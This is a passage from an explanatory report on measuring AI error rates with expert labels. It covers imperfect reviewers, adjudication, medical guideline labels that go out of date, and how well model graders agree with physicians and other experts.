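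Agreement was much higher in *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), where five security engineers decided whether alerts in 794 simulated incidents were real attacks. They agreed on 94.2%, with a kappa of 0.87. However, one engineer labelled each case and another reviewed that label, which probably produces more agreement than two independent readings would. *SIR-Bench* also gives the same figures for a separate exercise in which analysts scored reports independently, so it is unclear which procedure produced them.

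### What imperfect labels do to a measured error rate

The hospital's sample size of 1,825 assumed that every label was correct. In practice, doctors miss some errors and reject some good drafts. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that they catch, and specificity is the share of good drafts that they pass. If the true error rate is p, the rate they report is

measured rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

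If 5% of draft summaries contain an error, and reviewers catch 80% of those and wrongly flag 3% of the good drafts, they report an error rate of 4% + 2.85%, or 6.85%. In a round of 1,825 drafts, they catch 73 of the 91 errors and wrongly reject 52 of the 1,734 good drafts. The reported rate is too high because good drafts are so much more common that the 52 wrongly rejected outnumber the 18 errors missed.

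Lower specificity makes the distortion worse. According to Begimher and colleagues, experienced security analysts typically detect 85% to 90% of real attacks and dismiss 70% to 80% of false alarms. If 5% of alerts were real, analysts at the midpoints of those ranges would label 28% of all alerts as real.

If the hospital knows how accurate its reviewers are, it can solve the formula for the true rate:

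p = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, p is 0.0385/0.77, which recovers the 5%. Dividing by 0.77 also magnifies the sampling error. With 1,825 labels, the measured rate of 6.85% has a margin of about 1.2 points, and the corrected rate has a margin of 1.5 points. To reduce the corrected rate's margin to one point, the hospital would need about 4,130 labels, more than twice as many as with perfect reviewers.

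That calculation treats sensitivity and specificity as known, and the result depends heavily on specificity. The same measurement implies an error rate of 3.75% if the true specificity is 96% instead of 97%, and 6.2% if it is 98%. At 93%, the formula gives a negative rate, which means that the assumed specificity is wrong or that the sample was unrepresentative by chance. To estimate specificity within one percentage point, the hospital's doctors would need to read about 1,120 drafts already known to be good. They would also need to read about 60 drafts with known errors to estimate sensitivity within ten points. With the uncertainty in the measured rate, sensitivity and specificity combined, the corrected rate would be 5% plus or minus about two points.

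Reviewers' sensitivity also depends on the kind of error. In the paediatric emergency trial, doctors removed most of the unsupported additions but missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. If a new version of the assistant made fewer additions and more abbreviation errors, the measured error rate could fall while the true rate stayed the same. The hospital would have to measure its reviewers' sensitivity again to notice.

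### More readers, adjudication and models of each reader

When experts disagree because they lack context, supplying it is often the cheapest remedy. Zhang and colleagues found that severity scores diverged less after the start of 2025, when very short descriptions of flaws became much rarer. The share of scoring bodies that typically differed from the national database on at least one component fell from 48% to 16%. The timing doesn't prove that longer descriptions caused the change, but several of the bodies had named missing detail as a reason for disagreement. For the hospital, supplying context means having experts open the full patient record, which lengthens every reading.

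The other remedies combine several verdicts. The table below applies them to a round of 1,825 summaries at $30 a reading, with a true error rate of 5%. It assumes that each reader has the same accuracy as above and makes mistakes independently of the others.

| Procedure | Reported error rate | Cost of the round |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 6.9% | $54,750 |
| Two readers, one rejection is enough | 10.4% | $109,500 |
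| Two readers, both must reject | 3.3% | $109,500 |
| Two readers, a third settles disagreements | 4.7% | $113,400 |
| Three readers, majority vote | 4.7% | $164,250 |

A second reader improves the estimate little unless the hospital has a good rule for resolving disagreements. If an independent third reader adjudicates only the cases where the first two disagree, the labels are the same as if all three voted on every case, because a third opinion can't change the result when the first two agree. The doctors would disagree on about 130 summaries, so adjudication would add only $3,900 to the cost of two readers. A senior adjudicator would cost more per case but might be more accurate.

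None of this works if the readers all make the same mistakes. The reported rate would then stay at 6.9% however many of the three doctors read each summary. Voting can even reduce the number of errors caught. The doctors in the emergency trial caught 27% of the abbreviation errors, and a majority vote of three such doctors would catch only 18%.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to weight experts by their reliability without knowing the right answers. The method starts with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority verdict. It uses those answers to estimate how often each expert makes each kind of mistake, then uses those error rates to recalculate the probable answers. It repeats the two steps until the results stop changing. The output is a probability for each possible answer in each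 case and an estimated sensitivity and specificity for each expert.

The method takes very little computing, but it needs several readers, usually at least three, whose cases overlap. It is less reliable when errors are rare, since a doctor who reads 200 summaries will see only about ten errors from which to estimate sensitivity. It also assumes that readers make their mistakes independently, so it would overestimate their accuracy if they tended to miss the same errors. It suits a group like the AIReg-Bench annotators, where it could adjust for strict and lenient readers instead of discarding them. It would probably help little in HealthBench, because so little of the variation came from consistent differences between physicians.

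### Whether to force a consensus

The case for consensus is that organisations have to act on the label. A hospital must either send a draft or correct it, and it can't calculate an error rate until it decides which drafts count as wrong. Discussion can also correct oversights, since a doctor who missed a line in the notes will usually change their verdict once a colleague points it out. The HealthBench results give this view some support, because missing information was associated with more disagreement and genuine medical uncertainty was not.

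Critics reply that a single answer can hide a real dispute. Borgohain and Mariathas trace this argument to Aroyo and Welty, who in 2015 challenged the assumption that every case has one true label. They also cite studies of breast biopsies in which pathologists' agreement was 75.3% overall but only 48% for borderline abnormal cells. A panel can vote on a borderline biopsy, but the case remains ambiguous. If the label records only the result of the vote, an AI that sides with the minority is marked just as wrong as one that misses an obvious cancer.

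High agreement can also have causes other than careful judgement. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) studied 74,909 security alerts and found that the category assigned by the alerting software predicted the analyst's verdict almost perfectly. They warn that if past verdicts shaped those categories, the labels may repeat the organisation's old biases.

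The HealthBench evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Its uncertainty categories describe the patient's question rather than the answer physicians were judging, and they leave most of the disagreement unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas also couldn't reliably predict which cases would divide physicians. Their best model based on features such as answer length scored 0.58, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The hospital therefore can't identify the real disputes in advance and send only those to a panel.

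The hospital can, however, record each doctor's verdict and reason before any discussion, and keep both with the adjudicated label. This adds very little to the cost, because the hospital has already paid for the readings. In the example, it could report that 4.7% of summaries were wrong after adjudication and that its doctors had initially disagreed on 7%. If the reasons showed that many of those disagreements were about what a family doctor needs to know, the hospital would have to write a rule to settle them, because more readings wouldn't.

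## How fast expert labels go out of date

A label that every doctor agreed on can become wrong. Suppose one of the hospital's patients has a 3.5-centimetre lung tumour that has spread to several groups of lymph nodes in the middle of the chest, on the same side as the tumour, but no further. Until the end of 2024, the standard staging manual classed this cancer as stage IIIA, so a doctor would have passed a summary that gave that stage. The edition that took effect on 1 January 2025 classes it as stage IIIB. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show how an old rule can lead to the wrong treatment. Surgery after drug treatment is an expected option at stage IIIA, whereas doctors commonly treat stage IIIB with chemotherapy and radiotherapy, without an operation.

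Label expiry happens when a once correct label becomes wrong. Here a new rule caused it, and the remedy is to relabel the cases that the rule affects. Labels can also lose their value while remaining correct. A payment that an analyst correctly marked as fraudulent in 2023 is still an example of fraud, but fraudsters may have changed their methods since, so a test made of 2023 payments may no longer resemble the payments a bank has to check. Similarly, if the vendor replaces the model behind the discharge assistant, the hospital's 1,825 verdicts still describe the old drafts correctly, but they don't measure how often the new model is wrong. Relabelling the old payments or drafts would waste money, because the bank and the hospital need labels on new ones.

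### Medical questions whose answers changed

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, looked for answers that had changed in the Cochrane Collaboration's systematic reviews, which pool the research on a medical question. They collected the summaries of reviews published from 2000 to January 2024. A language model turned each summary into a question and a verdict on whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. The dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions. A physician and a biomedical engineer checked 100 of them and found 92% of the verdicts correct.

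Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and its verdict had changed on 512 of them, a third. The two annotators checked all 512 by hand. One of the questions was whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. In 2011 Cochrane called for better studies, and in 2019 it concluded that the drugs may help, though perhaps only a little.

That one-third share is not a yearly rate, because the time between reviews varied. It may also be too high for medicine in general, since Cochrane updates reviews as new evidence appears. Another 12,122 questions had only one review. If they were included and none of their answers had changed, the share would be under 4%. Many of the changes were mild. The most common was from insufficient evidence to a definite answer. In those cases the old label was out of date but had not recommended anything harmful.

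Vladika and colleagues scored eight language models on the 512 questions, once against the latest verdicts and once against the superseded ones. Six of the eight scored higher against the superseded verdicts. Llama 3.3 ranked last against the superseded verdicts but second against the latest ones, so a buyer who used the superseded verdicts would have rejected one of the better models. All eight models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

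Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, searched clinical guidelines, which are medical societies' recommendations for treating a condition, and found 3,411 series in which one organisation had issued several versions on the same topic. Where they had the full texts, a language model compared the newest version with each earlier one, and a second model checked the differences. This produced TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions that each offer the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%.

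The models' accuracy fell gradually on newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at the date their training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that recent guidelines appear less often in training data because fewer people have had time to cite them. The models were even worse at recalling what earlier guidelines had recommended, and were only 25% to 54% as accurate as on current recommendations. This is a problem for incident reviews, because a draft the hospital sent in 2022 has to be judged by the 2022 rule. The hospital should therefore keep its expired labels, with their dates, instead of overwriting them.

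### A test that marked correct answers wrong

In August 2026, Huang and colleagues reported that many answers in MedGUIDE, a benchmark with questions on liver cancer and the most common type of lung cancer, were out of date. The answers came from the 2024 guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), a group of US cancer centres. When experts compared them with the latest guidelines, 92.2% of the liver answers still held, but only 43.8% of the lung answers did. The NCCN issues four to six versions of the lung guideline a year, compared with one to three for liver.

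The researchers then taught the 2026 guidelines to Qwen3-4B, a small language model. They wrote the same updates as four kinds of exam question and trained a separate copy of the model on each. They tested the copies on MedGUIDE and on SEER-Bench, a new set of 1,992 cases written from cancer registry records, with answers that follow the current staging rules. The percentages of correct answers were as follows:

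| Version of the model | Lung, outdated key | Lung, current key | Liver, mostly unchanged key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.7 | 44.8 | 63.1 |
| Trained on matching questions | 23.2 | 58.4 | 82.1 |
| Trained on multiple-select questions | 24.7 | 56.5 | 72.6 |
| Trained on fill-in-the-blank questions | 28.7 | 55.1 | 66.4 |
| Trained on short-answer questions | 26.8 | 53.2 | 67.9 |

All four trained copies improved on the current lung questions and got worse on the outdated ones. The copy that scored best on the current questions scored worst on the outdated ones. A developer who had only the old lung test would have concluded that the training had failed and kept the original model. The two lung tests aren't fully comparable, since MedGUIDE covers care decisions and SEER-Bench covers staging, but the liver results also suggest that the training worked.

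Four other updated versions of Qwen, which looked up guideline passages or had new facts edited into them, also scored below the original on the outdated lung questions. The outdated answer key was probably not the only reason, because one of the edited versions also did worse on liver cancer. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, seven of the eight updated versions scored below the original. The fill-in-the-blank version scored higher, at 42.4% compared with 36.4%. In these experiments, an outdated key usually penalised up-to-date models.

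High scores on an outdated answer key are also suspect. If current answers count as wrong wherever the guideline has changed, a model that followed the current guideline perfectly would score 43.8% on the lung questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1%, so it would have given the outdated answer to at least 41% of them.

### How long guideline recommendations last

Survival analysis, which medical researchers normally use to study how long patients live, can also measure how quickly clinical recommendations go out of date. Researchers follow a fixed set of recommendations from publication and record when each one stops being valid. *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations* (Martínez García, Sanabria and colleagues, 2015) drew on an earlier survival study of 113 recommendations from four Spanish guidelines, on depression, childhood obesity, prostate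 cancer and stroke. Research published over the next four to five years gave grounds to update 25 of them, so 78% were still valid.

COVID-19 advice expired much faster. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,182 recommendations from NICE, which issues clinical guidelines in England, between March 2020 and August 2022. A quarter had been updated or withdrawn after 332 days and half after 739. Recommendations about drugs lasted a median of 335 days, compared with 775 for other treatments. The updates include small edits to the wording, so these figures overstate how often the medical advice itself changed.

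If labels expire at a constant rate r, the share still valid after t years is e^(−rt). The table uses this formula to put the studies on a common scale. The MedGUIDE rate is based on the assumption that its key was two years old when the experts checked it. A rate of 41% a year means that about 34% of labels expire in the first year, because the rate applies continuously to the labels that are still valid.

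| What the labels depend on | Observed share still valid | r per year | Valid after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver cancer guideline | 92.2% after about 2 years | 4% | 96% | 89% | 82% |
| Four Spanish guidelines | 78% after about 4.6 years | 5% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| NICE COVID-19 guidelines | 50% after 739 days | 34% | 71% | 36% | 18% |
| Lung cancer guideline | 43.8% after about 2 years | 41% | 66% | 29% | 13% |
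| NICE COVID-19 drug advice | 50% after 335 days | 76% | 47% | 10% | 2% |

The rates for the two cancers differ tenfold, so an average for medicine, or even for oncology, would be of little use to a hospital department. The five-year figures for lung cancer and COVID-19 are extrapolated from about two years of data.

A constant rate is also only an approximation. *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* examined 17 US guidelines and estimated that half were outdated after 5.8 years. It estimated that 90% were still valid at 3.6 years, whereas a constant rate would have left about 65%. Few of the guidelines expired in the first 3.6 years, and many expired in the next 2.2. Old labels may therefore need checking more often than new ones.

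An official guideline can also stay in force after the evidence has changed. McFarlane and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which whole NICE guidelines had a median life of 5 years. In a separate set of nine NICE guidelines, *Updated recommendations* found a median of 7.2 years between versions. A hospital has to decide whether a label expires when the evidence changes or when the guideline does. The guideline's date is easier to establish, but relying on it could keep a label in the bank for years after specialists stopped agreeing with that label.

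The strength of the evidence behind a label partly predicts whether it will last. 2 Minute Medicine describes a study in which about 80% of the strongest recommendations from two US heart associations stayed the same in the next version of the guidelines. Recommendations based on several randomised trials were less likely to be reversed, downgraded or dropped than those based on a single trial or on expert opinion.

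Most of the hospital's labels probably last longer than any of these recommendations. If a doctor rejected a draft because it gave the wrong dose or left out a paused tablet, that verdict depends on the patient's record, which a new guideline doesn't change. Only verdicts on things like the follow-up plan or the cancer stage depend on medical rules. If one label in ten depended on such rules, and 10% of those labels expired each year, about 1% of all the labels would expire each year.

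### Law, security and finance

None of these studies measures how fast labels go out of date in law, security or finance, and there is little reason to expect medicine's rates to apply there. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in which an official source reversed or replaced earlier guidance, including 100 in law, 87 in medicine and 60 in software. It includes only guidance that changed, so it can't show what share of legal or technical rules change each year.

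One of their examples suggests that a yearly average would be misleading in law anyway. In 2024, the US Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes for four decades. A set of labels on administrative law might have stayed almost entirely correct for all that time, until every label that relied on *Chevron* became wrong at once. It is therefore more useful for a law firm to know how many of its labels depend on the same rule.

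In software, a label that marks code as correct can expire when the maker withdraws a function the code uses. In security, much of the change comes from attackers. A program that an analyst correctly labelled as malicious stays malicious, but attackers write new ones that look different. Fraudsters also change their methods, and a bank may be slow to notice a new one because some outcome labels, such as disputed charges, arrive late.

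An organisation can measure how fast its own labels go out of date. A law firm could draw 200 year-old labels at random and have lawyers judge the same cases under today's law. If 10% of the verdicts changed, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way. Some verdicts would change only because lawyers disagree, so the firm would count only the changes that the lawyers could attribute to a specific statute or ruling. For fraud or malware, it is better to run the same detector on labelled cases from last year and from this year, and compare how many it catches.

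### When the AI system changes

*EuroExec* shows how much work a new model can create for people who rely on human graders. In that paper, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had 47 experts write 413 questions about European business decisions, 74 of them in finance. Each question came with a checklist of five to ten points that a good answer should cover. For each question, two experts then graded the answers from six AI models. The answers averaged about 7,500 words, and each expert took around five hours to grade all six, so the grading took more than 4,000 hours in total.

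Researchers can reuse the questions and checklists to test a new model, but experts have to grade its answers. At the same pace, that would take about 690 hours for each new model. Arnal and colleagues warn that adding newer models becomes infeasible over time without repeating the whole study, because the organisation loses access to the original graders. Replacing them is risky because experts grade differently. The correlation between two experts' rubric scores for the same answer was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. A new panel might therefore score a model higher because its members are more lenient.

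Other results in the same study suggest a solution that takes less expert time. The ten harshest and ten most lenient graders ranked the models in almost the same order, and about 100 questions were typically enough to separate each model from the next. A new panel could therefore grade the new model and two of the old ones on 100 questions, which would take about 500 hours. This would place the new model in the ranking but give a less precise score than the full set.

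The hospital has the same problem whenever the vendor replaces the assistant's model, because a new round of 1,825 verdicts costs $109,500. It can save some of that work if the doctors record, along with each pass or rejection, the facts that a correct summary of the patient's stay must contain. They can then check the new model's drafts against those lists without reading the whole record again. They would still have to look for invented facts, which a list of required facts can't cover.

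Automatic graders also go out of date. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained model graders to pick the correct one of two answers to a maths problem. They used three grader models and trained each with three methods, on answers from older, weaker models. All nine graders became less accurate, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points, when tested on answers from newer, stronger models.

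Newer models' mistakes may simply be harder to spot, which would lower any grader's accuracy. To separate that from the effect of old training data, Singh and colleagues also trained graders on the newer answers. On the same test, these graders scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher than those trained on older answers, so outdated training data accounted for some of the errors. Graders trained on the newer answers also did fairly well on older ones, with changes ranging from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1. Unfamiliar questions were often a bigger problem than unfamiliar models, and lowered some graders' scores by as much as 10.2 points.

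The maths problems had known answers, so the researchers could label new training data for free. A hospital that had trained a grader on its doctors' verdicts would need doctors to label the new assistant's drafts. The loss might also be larger or smaller for discharge summaries. Even so, the experiment gives the hospital a good reason to retest its grader after every change of model and after the assistant is introduced on a new ward.

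### What upkeep costs

If a bank of N labels expires at a yearly rate r, about rN labels expire each year. If each label costs c, renewing them costs about rNc a year. The hospital has 1,825 labels at $60 each, so at an assumed rate of 10%, about 183 would expire each year and renewing them would cost about $11,000. If the hospital never renewed any, 61% would still be valid after five years at that rate. Renewal would cost about $4,400 a year at the liver cancer rate and about $45,000 at the lung cancer rate.

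These sums are small compared with the $438,000 a year that quarterly monitoring would cost. Monitoring uses new drafts each time, so it doesn't depend on old labels. The hospital would use the bank to test a new version of the assistant before release, or to check whether a model grader's grades still match doctors'.

Undetected expired labels can do damage far out of proportion to the cost of renewing them. Suppose the bank holds a reference answer for each case, 10% of these answers have expired, and the assistant's true error rate is 5%. On the 90% of cases with valid answers, the test correctly marks 5% of the assistant's answers wrong. On the other 10%, it marks the assistant wrong whenever the assistant gives the current answer, which is 95% of the time. The measured error rate is therefore 4.5% + 9.5%, or 14%, nearly three times the true rate.

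To keep this distortion below one percentage point, the hospital can let only about 1.1% of the answers expire. If 10% expire each year, it would pass that limit in about six weeks, so an annual review would be much too late. If 1% expire each year, it would take just over 13 months.

### Finding the labels that have expired

The $11,000 estimate applies only if the hospital already knows which labels to renew. Having two doctors reread all 1,825 cases to find them would cost as much as the original round. The hospital could instead search the research literature for new evidence, but this is slow. In the Spanish study, a thorough search took 279 hours and identified all 25 outdated recommendations. Simpler search terms cut the time to 174 hours and found 22 of them. A search of a database of selected medical articles took 28 hours but found only 10. At an assumed $50 an hour, the thorough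 search would cost about $14,000, more than renewing the labels. It also returned 39,136 references for somebody to screen.

The hospital can leave most of this work to the organisations that write the guidelines, and watch for their revisions. This works best when the organisation updates quickly. NICE updated its COVID-19 guidelines an average of 29 days after the first sign that a recommendation needed it. When a guideline goes seven years between versions, the hospital would need its own specialists to report important changes sooner.

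The cheapest precaution is to date every label so the hospital can recheck the oldest first. But age alone is a weak guide, since MedGUIDE's liver and lung answers came from guidelines of the same year. Ahmed and colleagues found that dates alone did little for AI models either. They gave models an old document and asked the same question as of dates before and after the guidance changed, and the models adjusted their answers only slightly. When the researchers also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 or 50, depending on how the information was presented. Smaller models improved less.

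A label should therefore cite the rule behind it and, once that rule has changed, give the date it stopped applying. This matters even more if the hospital gives old labels to a model grader as examples. In another test by Ahmed and colleagues, a single outdated document led GPT-5.5 to abandon 74 of 83 medical answers it had previously got right.

In *SentryLine*, Kumar, Najpande and colleagues (2026) built a system that links advice to its source in this way. It answers questions about breast and prostate cancer from the guidelines of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, and each citation opens the relevant page. It warns the user that a recommendation is outdated only if it can quote a newer passage that replaces the recommendation. This rule should prevent many false alarms, but the system will miss changes that aren't stated in the new guideline.

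The evidence that such warnings improve answers is mixed. Kumar and colleagues included questions that set an outdated recommendation beside the current one. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, *SentryLine* answered 59.3% of these fully correctly, compared with 56.5% for the same model without guidelines. With DeepSeek-R1, *SentryLine* scored 50.9%, compared with 62.0% for a simple keyword search of the guidelines. A hospital could still use the links to find labels that depend on a revised page, since a doctor would then make the judgement.

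Comparing guideline versions automatically, as in TempoMed-Bench, could catch changes that aren't marked in the new text. A model would list the differences, and the hospital would send doctors only the labels linked to a changed recommendation. If a label came from a written rule that a program can apply, the hospital could rewrite the rule instead of relabelling each case.

If the comparison flagged twice as many labels as had expired, two doctors could recheck them for about $22,000 a year, a fifth of the cost of rereading everything. The changes it missed would matter more than the false alarms. If 10% of the labels expired each year, as assumed, and the comparison missed 12% of those, as the simpler literature search did, about 1.2% of the bank would expire unnoticed each year. That would be enough to raise a measured error rate of 5% to about 6% within a year, and the error would grow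 every year until someone reread the whole bank.

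## Model graders that apply experts' criteria

The hospital's doctors look for much the same things in every summary: the diagnosis, the changes in medicines and the follow-up. If they write those criteria down once, as a rubric, a model grader can apply them to every draft. Doctors then score a sample of the drafts the model has graded, without seeing its verdicts. Where the verdicts differ, the doctors rewrite the criterion or the model's instructions, then test the new version on fresh drafts.

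### A rubric for discharge summaries

Suppose a patient came in with pneumonia, and the ward stopped her blood pressure tablets because her pressure had fallen. The assistant's draft covers the pneumonia well but leaves out the tablets. A grader using this invented rubric would score it as follows:

| Criterion | Points | Verdict on the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the main diagnosis and treatment | 5 | Met |
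| Lists every medicine started, stopped or changed, with the reason | 8 | Not met |
| Says what follow-up the patient needs and who will arrange it | 5 | Met |
| Mentions test results that are still pending | 4 | Met |
| Puts the family doctor's tasks in one place | 2 | Met |
| States something that the patient's record doesn't support | −8 | Not found |

HealthBench adds up the points for the criteria that apply to an answer, including the negative ones, and divides the total by the most the answer could have earned. The draft gets 16 of 24 points, or 67%. If it had also invented an allergy, it would have lost 8 points and scored 33%.

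To measure an error rate, the hospital needs to mark each draft as a pass or a fail, and a score of 67% doesn't settle which it is. In *ProMedical*, Geng and colleagues compare two medical answers and rank the one with fewer safety violations higher, however good the other is in other respects. The hospital could likewise fail any draft that misses a change in medicines or states something unsupported, whatever its total score.

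A model can draft criteria for experts to review. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to draft changes that adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and about a thousand criteria for use in Japan. Specialists accepted the model's version of 80.7% of the criteria and rewrote 4.4% from scratch. But the model mostly added conditions, and doctors had to adjust the points, split criteria that combined two requirements and remove duplicates.

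Physicians' rubrics contain mistakes too. Hisada and colleagues found a HealthBench criterion that deducted 8 points for correct first aid, and a case whose rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping the same medicine. Other criteria were wrong only when used in another country. In a case about chest pain, the translated rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 answers met that criterion. When it required the Japanese number instead, 48 did. A grader will apply a bad criterion to every draft, so the doctors' sample has to test the rubric as well as the grader.

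### Paying per criterion instead of per summary

A rubric requires experts' time once per criterion instead of once per output. The physicians in *JHealthBench-L* supplied 997 verdicts to test the graders. The chosen grader then made about 55,000 verdicts on its own, applying 1,022 criteria to three answers from each of 18 models.

Each HealthBench criterion applies to one conversation, so it is worth writing when many models answer the same question. Every discharge summary concerns a different patient, so the hospital needs general criteria like those in the table. The grader then has to work out from the record which medicines changed. This is harder than looking for a fact a doctor has already named.

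Suppose two doctors each spend 20 hours on the rubric, at $180 an hour. That would cost $7,200. Having two doctors then read 200 drafts to check the grader would cost another $12,000. The total of $19,200 is less than a fifth of the price of one round of 1,825 labels. The grader can then score all 4,600 drafts a month, which removes the sampling error but leaves the grader's own errors.

Only about ten of those 200 drafts would be wrong, which is too few to estimate precisely how many errors the grader misses. If it caught eight of the ten, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The hospital can correct the grader's total statistically, but this also requires enough expert labels.

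The choice of drafts for doctors to check also matters. Metric Match, a method by Unell and colleagues, has several other models score every case, which is cheap, and calculates how well the grader agrees with them overall. It then draws 20 random samples of the size the experts can label and keeps the one in which the grader's agreement with the other models is closest to the overall figure. Experts label only that sample. Across 15 datasets, this reduced the error in estimating the grader's agreement with people by 18.7% on average, compared with a single random sample, and needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy.

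Metric Match works only if a sample that is typical of agreement between models is also typical of agreement between the grader and people. If all the models overlook the same kind of omission, doctors can't use the models' agreement to find it. A hospital that used the method would be wise to add some randomly chosen drafts to the sample.

### How closely graders match experts

An often-cited negative result is now out of date. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models the written guidelines that experts had followed and 200 cases from each of five datasets in finance, law and biomedicine. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, matched the experts' labels 64% to 69% of the time on average. Scores varied much more between tasks than between these averages. The four models scored 84% to 87% on one legal dataset and 43%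 to 47% on the other. Asking them to reason step by step slightly lowered all four averages.

Newer studies use stronger models and usually give them a narrower task, which is to decide whether an answer meets one criterion. *JHealthBench-L* compared nine grader set-ups with physicians' judgements. Two physicians judged each criterion, and a review group settled their disagreements. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had three physicians apply 1,296 criteria to one model's answers about laboratory reports. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested the open model Gemma-4-31B on the 29,511 physician-labelled cases that OpenAI had used to validate HealthBench's original grader, GPT-4.1.

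Two studies cover business work, including finance. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader based on GPT-5 to compare pieces of professional work the way their experts had. In *EuroExec*, Arnal and colleagues had DeepSeek v4-Pro fill in the same score sheets as the experts.

| Source | Grader | Measure | Grader's agreement with experts | Experts' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
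| Borgohain and Mariathas, on HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | Macro-F1 | 0.709 | 0.57 to 0.73, by theme |
| *MeditronFO*, on HealthBench | Gemma-4-31B | Macro-F1 | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| Hisada and colleagues | Nine set-ups | Balanced F1 | 0.795 to 0.851 | 0.756 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Purpose-built grader | Macro-F1 | 0.930 | 0.904 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | GPT-5 | Agreement | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| Arnal and colleagues | DeepSeek v4-Pro | Rank correlation of rubric scores | 0.48 | 0.35 |

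The measures and tasks differ between rows, so only the last two columns within a row can be compared. In four of the six rows, the grader agreed with experts more than experts agreed with each other.

Part of that lead can come from the way researchers calculate it. Suppose three doctors and a model grader are each right on 85% of yes-or-no verdicts and make their mistakes independently. Any two of the doctors agree on 74.5% of verdicts. The majority of the three doctors is right 94% of the time, so the grader agrees with the majority on 81%. The grader appears to beat the doctors by six points, even though it is no more accurate than any of them, because it is compared with the majority while each doctor is compared with one other doctor.

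*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in three tests of graders on software work. It gave people the same advantage by comparing each person with the pooled ratings of the others. On that basis, the best grader from each original study scored below the human figure overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on those older graders.

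The comparison in *JHealthBench-L* has this flaw, since it compared the graders with settled verdicts but the physicians with each other. *MeditronFO* avoids it by comparing both Gemma and the physicians with individual physicians' labels, and Gemma still did slightly better. Zhao and colleagues also compared each physician with a reference drawn from the others. On balance, a good grader in 2026 is about as reliable as one physician at applying a clear medical criterion.

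*EuroExec* shows that a grader's scores can correlate with experts' scores and still be inaccurate. The grader ranked answers much as the experts did, but it gave the best model 4.54 out of 5 where experts gave 4.14, and the weakest 2.72 where experts gave 3.04. Exaggerating the differences between models raised the correlation. A hospital that wants to know how often its assistant is wrong needs accurate scores as well as an accurate ranking.

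Changing the grader can also raise or lower the scores. On one part of HealthBench, Gemma scored the same model 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's grader had, but on other parts it gave higher scores. If the hospital replaces its grader, it should run the old and new graders on the same drafts for a while, or it may mistake the change of grader for a change in the assistant.

The evidence from law is older and weaker. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested AI models on a Polish exam for people who decide public procurement appeals, and automatic grading differed substantially from the examiners' assessments. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) used older open models on human rights cases, and most graders reached a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4 with a legal expert. That range is unreliable because it comes from only 30 documents.

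### What the grader has to see

A grader can't detect a wrong dose if it reads only the draft. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured how much this matters by giving the same graders a text with and without its source. They averaged the share of faulty statements a grader flagged and the share of sound ones it left alone, so guessing would score 50%. Three graders scored 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. Their scores were this close even though the most expensive grader cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. For the hospital, giving the grader access to the record would probably help more than using a better model.

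The grader may need only part of the record to check the claims in a draft, but it has to read the rest to find omissions. On news summaries, the 11% of the source closest to the claims under test was enough to find 98% of the errors that the grader found with the full source. A similar reduction could shorten a 9,000-word record to about 1,000 words. Selecting passages this way works for an invented allergy, but a draft that omits the stopped tablets contains no claim that would lead to the right page of the record.

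Showing a grader a good example can reduce its precision. When the researchers added a correct reference summary alongside the source, the grader lost 82% of the precision it had gained from seeing the source. Many different summaries of the same article are acceptable, and the grader may have treated differences from the reference as mistakes. A hospital that gives its grader a doctor's letter as an example could have the same problem.

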